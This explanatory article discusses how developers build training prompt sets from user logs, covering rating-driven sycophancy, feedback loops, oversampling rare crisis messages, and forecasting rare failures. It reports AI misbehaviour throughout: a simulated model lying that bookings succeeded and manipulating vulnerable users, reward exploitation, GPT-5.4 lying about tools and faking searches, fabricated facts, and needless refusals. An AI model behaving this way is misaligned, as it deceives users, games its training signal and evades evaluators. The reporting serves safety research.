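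According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the model's flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. An A/B test that records immediate reactions is a poor check on a model trained on immediate reactions, because both the test and the training favour flattery.

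The case is good evidence that ratings can change a model for the worse, but not of a loop over several generations, since OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly. The logs may also have contributed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company as saying that people were asking ChatGPT about very personal matters more often than a year earlier, so a test set drawn from year-old logs would have included few of the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

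*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown the effect of several rounds in simulation, by repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving properly with everyone else.

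Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter bad conversations out of the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model often scored normally on standard sycophancy tests. In the simulation, the model could easily identify vulnerable users because it could read background notes hinting that they were gullible. Real users give fewer clues in a single message, though an assistant with a long memory of someone may have plenty. Counting people equally in the prompt set doesn't protect vulnerable users, because even a group that supplies a tiny share of the prompts can teach the model how to treat its members.

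Meta found several reasons why ratings mislead. People often ignored a clarifying question and gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so a model trained to predict ratings scored long answers above useful questions. People also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when the characters were thanking them and wishing them good night. Because some kinds of conversation get far more positive ratings than others, the model could predict ratings well by recognising romantic role-play and ignoring the quality of the reply. Nie and colleagues decided to use predicted ratings only to help choose example answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

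Meta's reward models preferred the twelfth version of its model to the previous one 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations with internal testers. When Meta released that version, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures, or a win rate above 65%, as an early warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward.

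Written feedback contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it is noisy. Liu and colleagues found that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people thanked models for answering requests that the models should have refused. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained a small model, Vicuna, on the results. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On the longer and harder requests in WildBench, using them lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation the researchers give is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

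### When old replies become prompts

A developer can discard every rating and still pass on the old model's habits, because the prefixes contain that model's replies. Nie and colleagues tested this by removing all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it couldn't reward them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns. A parallel run with the emojis also removed from the prompts would have been a stronger test.

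Meta now uses its own software to remove overused phrases such as "OMG" and repair broken formatting, in the prompts for reinforcement learning as well as the example answers. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%, although this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cleaning the prompts.

Conversations with an old model can still be useful for training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used WildChat conversations in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies. Their method shows a model the user's next message, measures how the message changes the probability the model gives each word of the earlier reply, and trains the model to make those changes without seeing the message. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on all five measures, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of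 following general instructions. A smaller Qwen model gained more on that test but lost 1.2 points on hard technical prompts.

The method can learn only from users who reply to the model's first answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of roughly 20,000 conversations because they ended after one answer. Presumably some of those users had got what they wanted and others had given up. Training on follow-up messages therefore favours people who are willing to correct the model.

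For some products, the developer can see what people eventually do. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud finally left in their files. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Code that has to work is a better guide than a quick rating, though a suggestion may also influence what the programmer keeps. Developers have no similar record of what someone does after asking about a rash.

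### Remedies and their failures

The simplest way to keep old replies out of the prompts is to use only the first message of each conversation. But first messages are only 27% of the user messages in WildChat, so this discards most of the data. It also removes most of the corrections. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages are new attempts with feedback, and a model that never trains on them gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Alternatively, the developer can keep the user's messages and have the new model write the replies between them, as Jin and colleagues did with Llama. The user's messages may then not fit the new replies. For example, a user may ask for a shorter answer when the new model has already given one.

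First messages also lack the requests that people have learned to avoid, and experienced users have already adapted their wording to the previous model. To test whether prefixes pass on a habit, such as using emojis, the developer can train one copy of the model on first messages and another on full prefixes. If only the second copy uses more and more emojis, the prefixes are the cause.

**Prompts from before exposure.** People who haven't yet used the model can't have adapted to it. Lantern's 1,500 recruits will supply such prompts, and the team could also use questions sent to a helpline before Lantern existed. But these prompts go out of date, and it is increasingly hard to find people who haven't adapted to some other assistant. They are most useful for comparison. If 12% of newcomers' first requests are in Swahili, but only 5% of requests from people who joined a year ago, Lantern may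 be discouraging Swahili, or it may have attracted different people. The team can check the earlier users' requests from their own first week. If 12% of those were also in Swahili, the change happened after they joined, which is what a loop would produce.

If one assistant refuses questions about tax and another answers them, the second assistant's log will contain the requests missing from the first's. Comparing logs fails when all the assistants have the same weakness, which is likely if their developers used similar data and rules. The logs may also differ because the assistants have different users. People who use both assistants are therefore the most informative, and a loop is likely if they send their tax questions to only one.

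A model may also learn less from borrowed or older logs. Meta trained two copies of one model, one with prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. Use per active user was 10.6% higher for the copy trained with the latest prompts. This is a good reason to use recent logs, but the measure covers only people who were still using the product, so it can't show the needs of those who had left.

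The most direct way to measure a model's effect on its log is to give a random group of users a version that handles B better and compare what the two groups ask for over the following months. If B makes up 10% of requests in one group and 9% in the other, the developer needs about 13,500 people in each group, with one request per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main outcome must be what people ask for, since ratings could favour the version that flatters them. A week is probably too short, because people who have given up on using Swahili need time to discover that the model has improved at it. The experiment also can't include anyone who has already left, and a responsible developer would not give one group worse medical advice to see whether they stop asking.

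**Following up departed users.** When people leave, their old requests stay in the logs, and the developer can study them if it is still allowed to use them. In the first round of the worked example, B makes up 10% of all requests but 31% of those that don't return. A difference that large is a strong reason to suspect a loop. The developer can also write to people who have left and ask why, but the angriest may not answer. Following up departed users also misses a user who no longer asks about her health but still asks for recipes, because her account looks active. The developer should therefore also track which kinds of request each continuing user has dropped.

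**Worst-group training.** Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. It minimises

E[ max(ℓ − η, 0)² ]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a threshold. Training ignores examples with losses below η and gives the others more influence the further above it they are. If B requests have a loss of 2, all others have a loss of 1, and η is 0.8, each B request has six times the influence of another request. With 10% of the prompts, B then has 40% of the influence. In the simulation with two equal groups, this kept accuracy at about 80%, while ordinary training usually failed the shrinking group after about 300 rounds. In the autocomplete study, it raised the share of minority-dialect participants who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, at a small cost to the majority.

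The method can't distinguish a neglected group from bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker's examples can look just like a minority's, and an assistant's logs contain a lot of nonsense and attempts to get around its rules. Meta had a milder form of this problem when it selected the prompts with the lowest average reward. This over-represented romantic and other role-play prompts by a factor of four, because long conversations got low scores regardless of difficulty. The team switched to selecting prompts on which the model's own answers varied most in quality.

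Worst-group training also cannot help with requests that have already disappeared from the log. To catch the decline earlier, the developer can keep a fixed set of old B prompts and score every new version of the model on it. If the average loss on recent logs keeps falling while the loss on the old B prompts rises, the model is probably improving for the people who stayed and getting worse for those who left.

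## Including rare requests with serious consequences

Keeping old prompts helps only with requests that were once common enough to collect, and some of the most serious requests have never been common. A woman who has just had a baby and believes that the radio is talking about her may write to an assistant about it only once. If the developer samples prompts at random, it will probably miss her message.

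If a share p of all prompts are of some rare type, the chance that a random set of n prompts contains none of them is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a type of request makes up one in 100,000 prompts, a set of 50,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none. The developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and 5 million to get 50 on average.

### How common sensitive conversations are

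OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the rates for ChatGPT. The figures for Claude come from an Anthropic study that The Decoder reported. The Claude figures cover conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not any harm followed.

| Type of conversation | Rate | Unit | Expected in 10,000 random units |
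|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | 0.07% | Users active in a week | 7 |
| Possible psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | 0.01% | Messages | 1 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (ChatGPT) | 0.15% | Users active in a week | 15 |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (ChatGPT) | 0.05% | Messages | 5 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to the assistant (ChatGPT) | 0.15% | Users active in a week | 15 |
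| Possible heightened emotional attachment to the assistant (ChatGPT) | 0.03% | Messages | 3 |
| Could distort the user's view of reality (Claude) | 1 in 1,300 | Conversations | 8 |
| Could displace the user's own values (Claude) | 1 in 2,100 | Conversations | 5 |
| Could lead to actions the user would not otherwise take (Claude) | 1 in 6,000 | Conversations | 2 |

The choice of sampling unit makes a large difference. Drawing one message from each of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 people who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning that week, but it would miss most of their messages about suicide. If each of those people sent 40 messages, two of which mentioned suicide, the sample would contain fewer than one such message on average.

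Even if five in 10,000 messages are suicidal, a large prompt set may include too few of each kind. A teenager who asks for help in English and a farmer who mentions his debts in Swahili need different replies. If the suicidal messages were split evenly among 50 combinations of language and situation, each combination would make up one in 100,000 messages.

Undesired replies are rarer than the requests that provoke them. Williams and colleagues found 3.7 undesired replies about self-harm per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, compared with 5.2 about other mental health problems and 32.1 about emotional reliance. A developer that checks 10,000 random conversations for failures will therefore probably find none involving self-harm.

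### Sampling by severity

The simplest correction is to sample each type of request in proportion to its prevalence multiplied by its severity:

n_k ∝ P_k × S_k

P_k is the share of prompts of type k, and S_k is a score for how much harm a bad answer would do. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". If each prompt counts equally in training, this makes the objective J weight an improvement by the harm at stake.

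Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, has a different purpose. It divides a fixed number of prompts among strata so as to estimate an average as precisely as possible:

n_h ∝ P_h × σ_h

Here σ_h is the standard deviation within stratum h. For failures, it is √(f_h(1 − f_h)), where f_h is the stratum's failure rate. If the goal is to estimate total harm, each failure counts S_h times, so the rule becomes n_h ∝ P_h × S_h × σ_h.

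The table divides 10,000 prompts among three invented types. Everyday requests make up 98.95% of the pool, with a severity of 1 and a failure rate of 2%. Questions about medicines make up 1%, with a severity of 20 and a failure rate of 5%. Suicidal messages make up 0.05%, with a severity of 500 and a failure rate of 10%.

| Method | Everyday | Medicines | Suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,895 | 100 | 5 |
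| Neyman, for the failure rate | 9,834 | 155 | 11 |
| Prevalence times severity | 6,874 | 1,389 | 1,737 |
| Neyman, for total harm | 5,388 | 1,695 | 2,917 |

Ordinary Neyman allocation hardly helps, because suicidal messages contribute so little to the average failure rate. The increase in the last two rows comes mostly from the severity scores, which are judgments. If the developer gave suicidal messages a severity of 50 instead of 500, sampling by prevalence times severity would include 206 of them instead of 1,737. A developer should therefore publish its scores and say who chose them.

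Importance sampling extends the same idea to individual prompts. The developer draws prompts from a distribution q that favours dangerous requests, then corrects for this:

estimated average = (1/n) × Σ_i f(x_i) × D(x_i)/q(x_i)

Let D(x) be prompt x's share of real traffic, f(x) the harm from the model's answer to it, and q(x) the probability of drawing it for the sample. As with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, every prompt that could contribute harm must have some chance of selection. The estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to D(x) × f(x), but the developer would need to know the harm already. A safer choice is to draw 90% of prompts from a distribution that gives more probability to suspected dangers and 10% from ordinary traffic, which keeps each prompt's weight, D(x)/q(x), from exceeding 10.

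Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original model. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

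The developer can leave the oversampling in place during training, because its purpose is to give dangerous requests more influence. To estimate how the model behaves in the real world, the developer has to correct for it. The model would fail on 3.8% of prompts in the set sampled by prevalence times severity, but on 2.0% in real traffic. Suicidal messages would also seem almost 350 times as common as they are. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its tests of difficult conversations don't represent average traffic.

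### Finding rare cases in two stages

A developer has to find suicidal messages before it can oversample them. Suppose a pool of 10 million prompts contains 100 such messages. A fast classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts. A slower model then checks each flagged prompt, keeping 95% of the suicidal messages and 1% of the wrongly flagged ones.

| Stage | True cases | Other prompts |
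|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the classifier | 80 | About 10,000 |
| After the slower check | 76 | About 100 |

The classifier correctly clears 99.9% of ordinary prompts, but fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags are true cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The slower check leaves about 176 prompts for people to read instead of 10,000, which is better for users' privacy.

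The slower model also needs to be able to report that it found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor, and recommends giving it a "nothing notable" option.

The 20 cases that the classifier misses may be the most useful ones for training the next model. If it missed cases at random, the 80 it found would represent them. But a classifier that learned from direct statements such as "I want to die" will more often miss indirect ones, such as a retired man's message that he has put his papers in order so that his wife won't have to. The set would then contain mostly direct statements, and a model trained on it could appear to improve while still failing people who express distress indirectly.

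There is some evidence that models have this weakness. The non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when they should have noticed the user's distress. A classifier that looks for requests for emotional support could also miss such requests.

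Checking a small random sample of unflagged prompts is unlikely to reveal the problem. The 20 missed cases are spread among almost 10 million prompts, so a random sample of 10,000 has a 98% chance of containing none. Finding none would be consistent with up to about 3,000 missed cases. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the developer would have to check about 1.4 million prompts.

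A better method is to search with a second classifier built from different examples, such as phrases that helpline workers hear. Suppose the first classifier finds 80 true cases, the second finds 60, and 48 appear in both lists. If the classifiers make independent mistakes, the estimated total is 80 × 60/48, or 100. If both rely on the same obvious phrases, their lists will overlap more. With an overlap of 57, the estimate would be only 84, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had found almost every case.

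The classifier also has to read the whole prefix, because a message can look harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become clear only over several messages or conversations. OpenAI had a model write short notes about earlier warning signs and trained ChatGPT to use them. A prompt set of only single messages can't teach a model to use earlier warning signs.

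The developer must also decide what counts as a case. Anthropic designed its detection system to recognise users' own distress, requests for help for someone else, and fiction about suicide or self-harm. These conversations need different replies, so each kind should be a separate stratum.

### Why crisis requests go missing

The 100 true cases include only those that reached the pool. Temporary chats, refusals of training use and privacy filters are all especially likely to remove requests about a crisis. Suppose 200 people make a certain kind of request. If 60 of them use temporary chats or refuse to let their chats be used for training, and filters remove the messages of another 40, then 100 cases reach the pool. The classifier finds 80 of these, which is 80% of the cases in the pool but only 40% of those that occurred.

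Rules that protect small groups can also hide rare requests. When Anthropic shares summaries of Claude conversations with outside researchers, it drops any cluster with too few users or conversations, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially. The summaries are not training data, but a developer that used them to list important types of request could miss the rarest ones.

Earlier replies may also have driven people away. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws when someone expresses suicidal thoughts may discourage them from seeking more help or make them feel dismissed or abandoned. If they stop raising the subject, this creates another feedback loop.

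Some people first open an assistant during a crisis, perhaps without an account, and never return. Their messages have no earlier conversations for context, and a developer that samples only established accounts will exclude them. The developer should therefore include new accounts in its search.

Counts of detected cases have the same weakness. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many episodes of self-harm or suicide one mental health chatbot missed, so the chatbot's reported figures are a lower bound.

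### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Even a good search can find only the requests in the pool. Several researchers have tried to predict rarer failures from the near misses in a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model misbehaves when it answers that prompt. This probability can be one in a million even if the model has never misbehaved in response to the prompt.

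They convert each elicitation probability u into a score,

ψ = −log(−log u)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. For prompts ten times rarer, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the bad behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the behaviour may never have appeared in the test.

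Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

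Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because estimating the probability of every harmful answer takes many samples. In a smaller test that used repeated samples, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The later set of prompts was at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Both sets always came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when people start asking different things.

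Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a single specific one. They took 309 harmful requests, had a model reword each one 25 times, and used 30% of the results to forecast the worst cases among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because versions of the same request could appear in both groups. A more worrying finding is that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore needs many phrasings of each dangerous request.

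*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test, using real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. The test measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case for all 11 models.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that a forecast from a small test can be too low when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective attempts to extract a password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The straight line described only the milder attempts, so the forecast was too low. Similarly, testing a model with people who state their distress openly may show nothing about how it treats someone who hides it in a request for a letter.

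The proposed solution is to train the model until its worst failures follow the forecast line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. But the developer still needs examples of the rare kinds of prompt to train on.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) also underestimated severe mistakes when it extrapolated from mild ones. Only four of its 21 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 at high severity, and none was too high. An underestimate is dangerous if it leads a developer to think they have enough prompts of a certain kind.

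Overestimating the probability of a rare event can be better than underestimating it, depending on how much harm each error does. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used very small models to compare methods for estimating events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some searches found no input that triggered the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Of two methods that avoided this, the one that tended to overestimate did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. For suicidal messages, where a missed failure could lead to a death, a developer should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. A forecast can show that a known type of request deserves more prompts, but it can't supply those prompts or reveal a type that nobody has thought of.

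### Needless refusals

Adding dangerous requests to the training prompts can make a model mistake ordinary requests for dangerous ones. Suppose that of 1,000 people who write "I can't do this anymore", 999 are tired of an essay or a job and one is suicidal. If the developer samples suicidal messages at 500 times the rate of everyday ones, as in the example with severity scores, they would make up a third of the training messages with these words. A model that learns those odds may refer a tired student to a crisis line.

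Some extra caution is reasonable, because failing to recognize that someone is suicidal is much worse than worrying a student. But the developer should account for that difference only once. If the reward already subtracts more points for a bad answer in a crisis, also sampling prompts by severity counts the harm twice.

The usual remedy is to pair each dangerous request with a harmless one that looks like it. For example, "I can't do this anymore" might follow an account of giving away possessions in one prompt and a complaint about a spreadsheet in the other. The reward should favour a supportive reply that asks about safety in the first case and practical help in the second. Because the final message is identical, the model can't score well on both by reacting to that message alone. The roughly 10,000 false alarms from the first classifier are a good source of harmless requests for these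 pairs, since they are real messages that resembled dangerous ones.

Even if the developer pairs each dangerous prompt with a harmless one, dangerous prompts will still be far more common in training than in real use. For messages that remain ambiguous even in context, the developer could match each dangerous prompt with several harmless ones, or reward answers that help with the request and briefly ask how the person is.

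Anthropic tests for both kinds of error, using invented requests about suicide and self-harm that are clearly dangerous, harmless or ambiguous. In results from late 2025, models responded as follows to single messages:

| Model | Appropriate replies to clear risk | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% |
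| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% |

The newer models handled clear cases of danger slightly better with almost no increase in refusals, so the trade-off appears small in those cases. Anthropic gives no figures for ambiguous requests, where the trade-off is likely to be largest. Longer conversations were harder, with Opus 4.5 responding appropriately in 86% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. These tests penalised both refusing too much and revealing too much, so the improvement probably didn't come from refusing more often.

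Anthropic found a trade-off in how readily its models disagree with users. When the company asked models to continue old conversations in which Claude may have flattered the user, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Haiku's training had put more emphasis on pushing back, which users sometimes found excessive.

OpenAI reports that its notes about earlier warning signs improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. However, a preference test could easily miss a problem that affects one conversation in 1,000.

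Training on a sensitive subject can also improve a model's responses on other subjects. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used a classifier to find requests for personal guidance. It added training data about guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, which flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 when advising on relationships. The improvement extended to other subjects. The new data may not account for all of the improvement, because the two models may have differed in other ways.

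None of these companies has published an experiment that varies only the share of dangerous prompts and measures both missed dangers and needless refusals. A developer has to run that comparison itself, for example with dangerous requests at 1%, 5% and 15% of the prompt set. The test should score any warning separately from the help given, because Transluce found that newer models increasingly suggest support while still supplying the harmful material the user asked for.

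### Scenarios written by experts

When the log has too few cases, the developer can ask experts to write more. A psychiatrist can describe early mania, and a debt adviser can describe someone about to borrow from a violent lender, without using anyone's private conversation. Experts can also write the kinds of requests that filters remove, then change one detail at a time to produce similar but harmless requests.

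OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, and others rated models' replies. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many of the prompts came from clinicians and how many from users. The clinicians judged that the new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a model trained on one expert's answers will sometimes learn behaviour that another would reject. Developers should have several experts judge each ambiguous case and should record any disagreements.

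Experts may also write prompts unlike those that people in a crisis send. A psychiatrist mostly sees people who have already reached psychiatric care, and describes symptoms in an orderly way. Someone in a crisis may write half a sentence, or ask only for help with a letter. If the developer's classifier relies on clear descriptions and its experts write them too, the experts' scenarios won't make up for the 20 missed cases.

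Real transcripts can correct some of this. *DelusionEval*, a test from Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), gives models messages and earlier context from the conversations of people who reported psychological harm. Anthropic also tests Claude on troubled conversations that users shared through its feedback button. But people who report harm or send feedback are unusual, because they recognised a problem and were well enough to describe it. Transluce used anonymised patterns from OpenAI's and Anthropic's chats to make its simulated users more realistic, without receiving the chats themselves.

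Lantern's team would need a mixture of these sources. If it divides its 2,000 prompts about serious harm equally among 40 types of request, it needs 50 of each. Suppose its pool has 3 million prompts and one type occurs once in 100,000. The pool then contains about 30 cases, of which the classifier finds 24. Experts could read those 24 and write the other 26, basing at least half of the new prompts on people who never state the danger directly. The team should label these 26 as invented and leave them out of any estimate of real-world rates, because they were not sampled from real users and so have no inclusion probability.

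## Testing the finished prompt set

Lantern's team can count the languages and topics in its finished set to check that they match the target statement, but two sets with the same counts can contain very different prompts. For example, health prompts might make up 8% of both sets but be mostly about diets in one and drug doses in the other. A stronger test is to use the prompts to predict how a model will behave after release, then compare the prediction with its actual behaviour. If the prediction is right, the prompts represented real use well, at least for that behaviour.

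### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of this kind is the one by Williams and colleagues. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps, shown here for GPT-5.4:

1. Draw user messages uniformly from the log of the previous model, GPT-5.2. Keep each message's prefix and delete what came later.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
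4. Write fixed instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Roughly 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations were with GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of finished work. They made similar forecasts retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then revised them after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

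The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Thirteen rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 across the three releases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that earlier models had answered badly, were right for seven (54%). The simulation's overall figure of 84% also covers deceptive behaviour, which the usual tests don't measure.

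To measure how far a forecast was from the actual rate, the researchers divided the larger of the two by the smaller:

error = max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast)

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
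| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21. An estimate that used GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

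Repeating the previous rate was in fact hard to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the actual result, K failures in N replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, mostly because of its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The comparison is also fragile, since the simulation had appeared slightly better on average until the team found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

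The simulation was a more accurate forecast than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rate changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a rate is about to change substantially. A developer can't know that beforehand, so it makes sense to calculate both forecasts and investigate any category where they disagree.

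### Old prompts and an imperfect environment

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the test environment doesn't behave like the real product. For example, a web search may return different results in the test. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own users. Let r(A→B) be the failure rate when model A answers prefixes from model B's conversations, and let r(5.4) be GPT-5.4's actual rate. Then

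r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the error from old prefixes, since only the prefixes differ, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can cancel. If old prefixes halve the estimate and the environment doubles it, the forecast looks perfect.

The environment contributed more than old prefixes to the largest errors. Old prefixes alone caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold miss. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the test replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

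Old prefixes had a limited effect, which supports using one model's log to choose prompts for the next model, at least over a few months. GPT-5.2's prefixes came from December and January, and GPT-5.4's conversations came from March.

But the comparison measures only failures, so it can miss a change in the needs that the prompts represent. If recipes replaced half the coding questions and the model failed equally rarely at both, the failure rates would stay the same. The test could also miss a slow feedback loop. In the earlier example, the share of Swahili letters in the log fell from 10% to 8.6% in the first round, a change far too small for this test to detect.

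The test also doesn't measure how often the assistant would fail non-users, because the forecast and the check both come from the same filtered log. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of its users' requests but would fail on 6% of non-users' requests, and half of all adults are non-users. A forecast of 2% would match the failure rate observed after release, although the rate for all adults would be 4%.

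OpenAI has kept using the method, with mixed success. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned of sometimes significant biases. It also suggested that removing personal details from conversations may have led the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they were not. A developer that cleans its training prompts this way should check that they still make sense.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared two simulations, one with GPT-5.5 answering GPT-5.5's prefixes and one with GPT-5.6 answering them, so that flaws in the environment would affect both. The median environment error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the software too much since making them. A developer should keep a working copy of the old test until it has the results to check its forecasts against.

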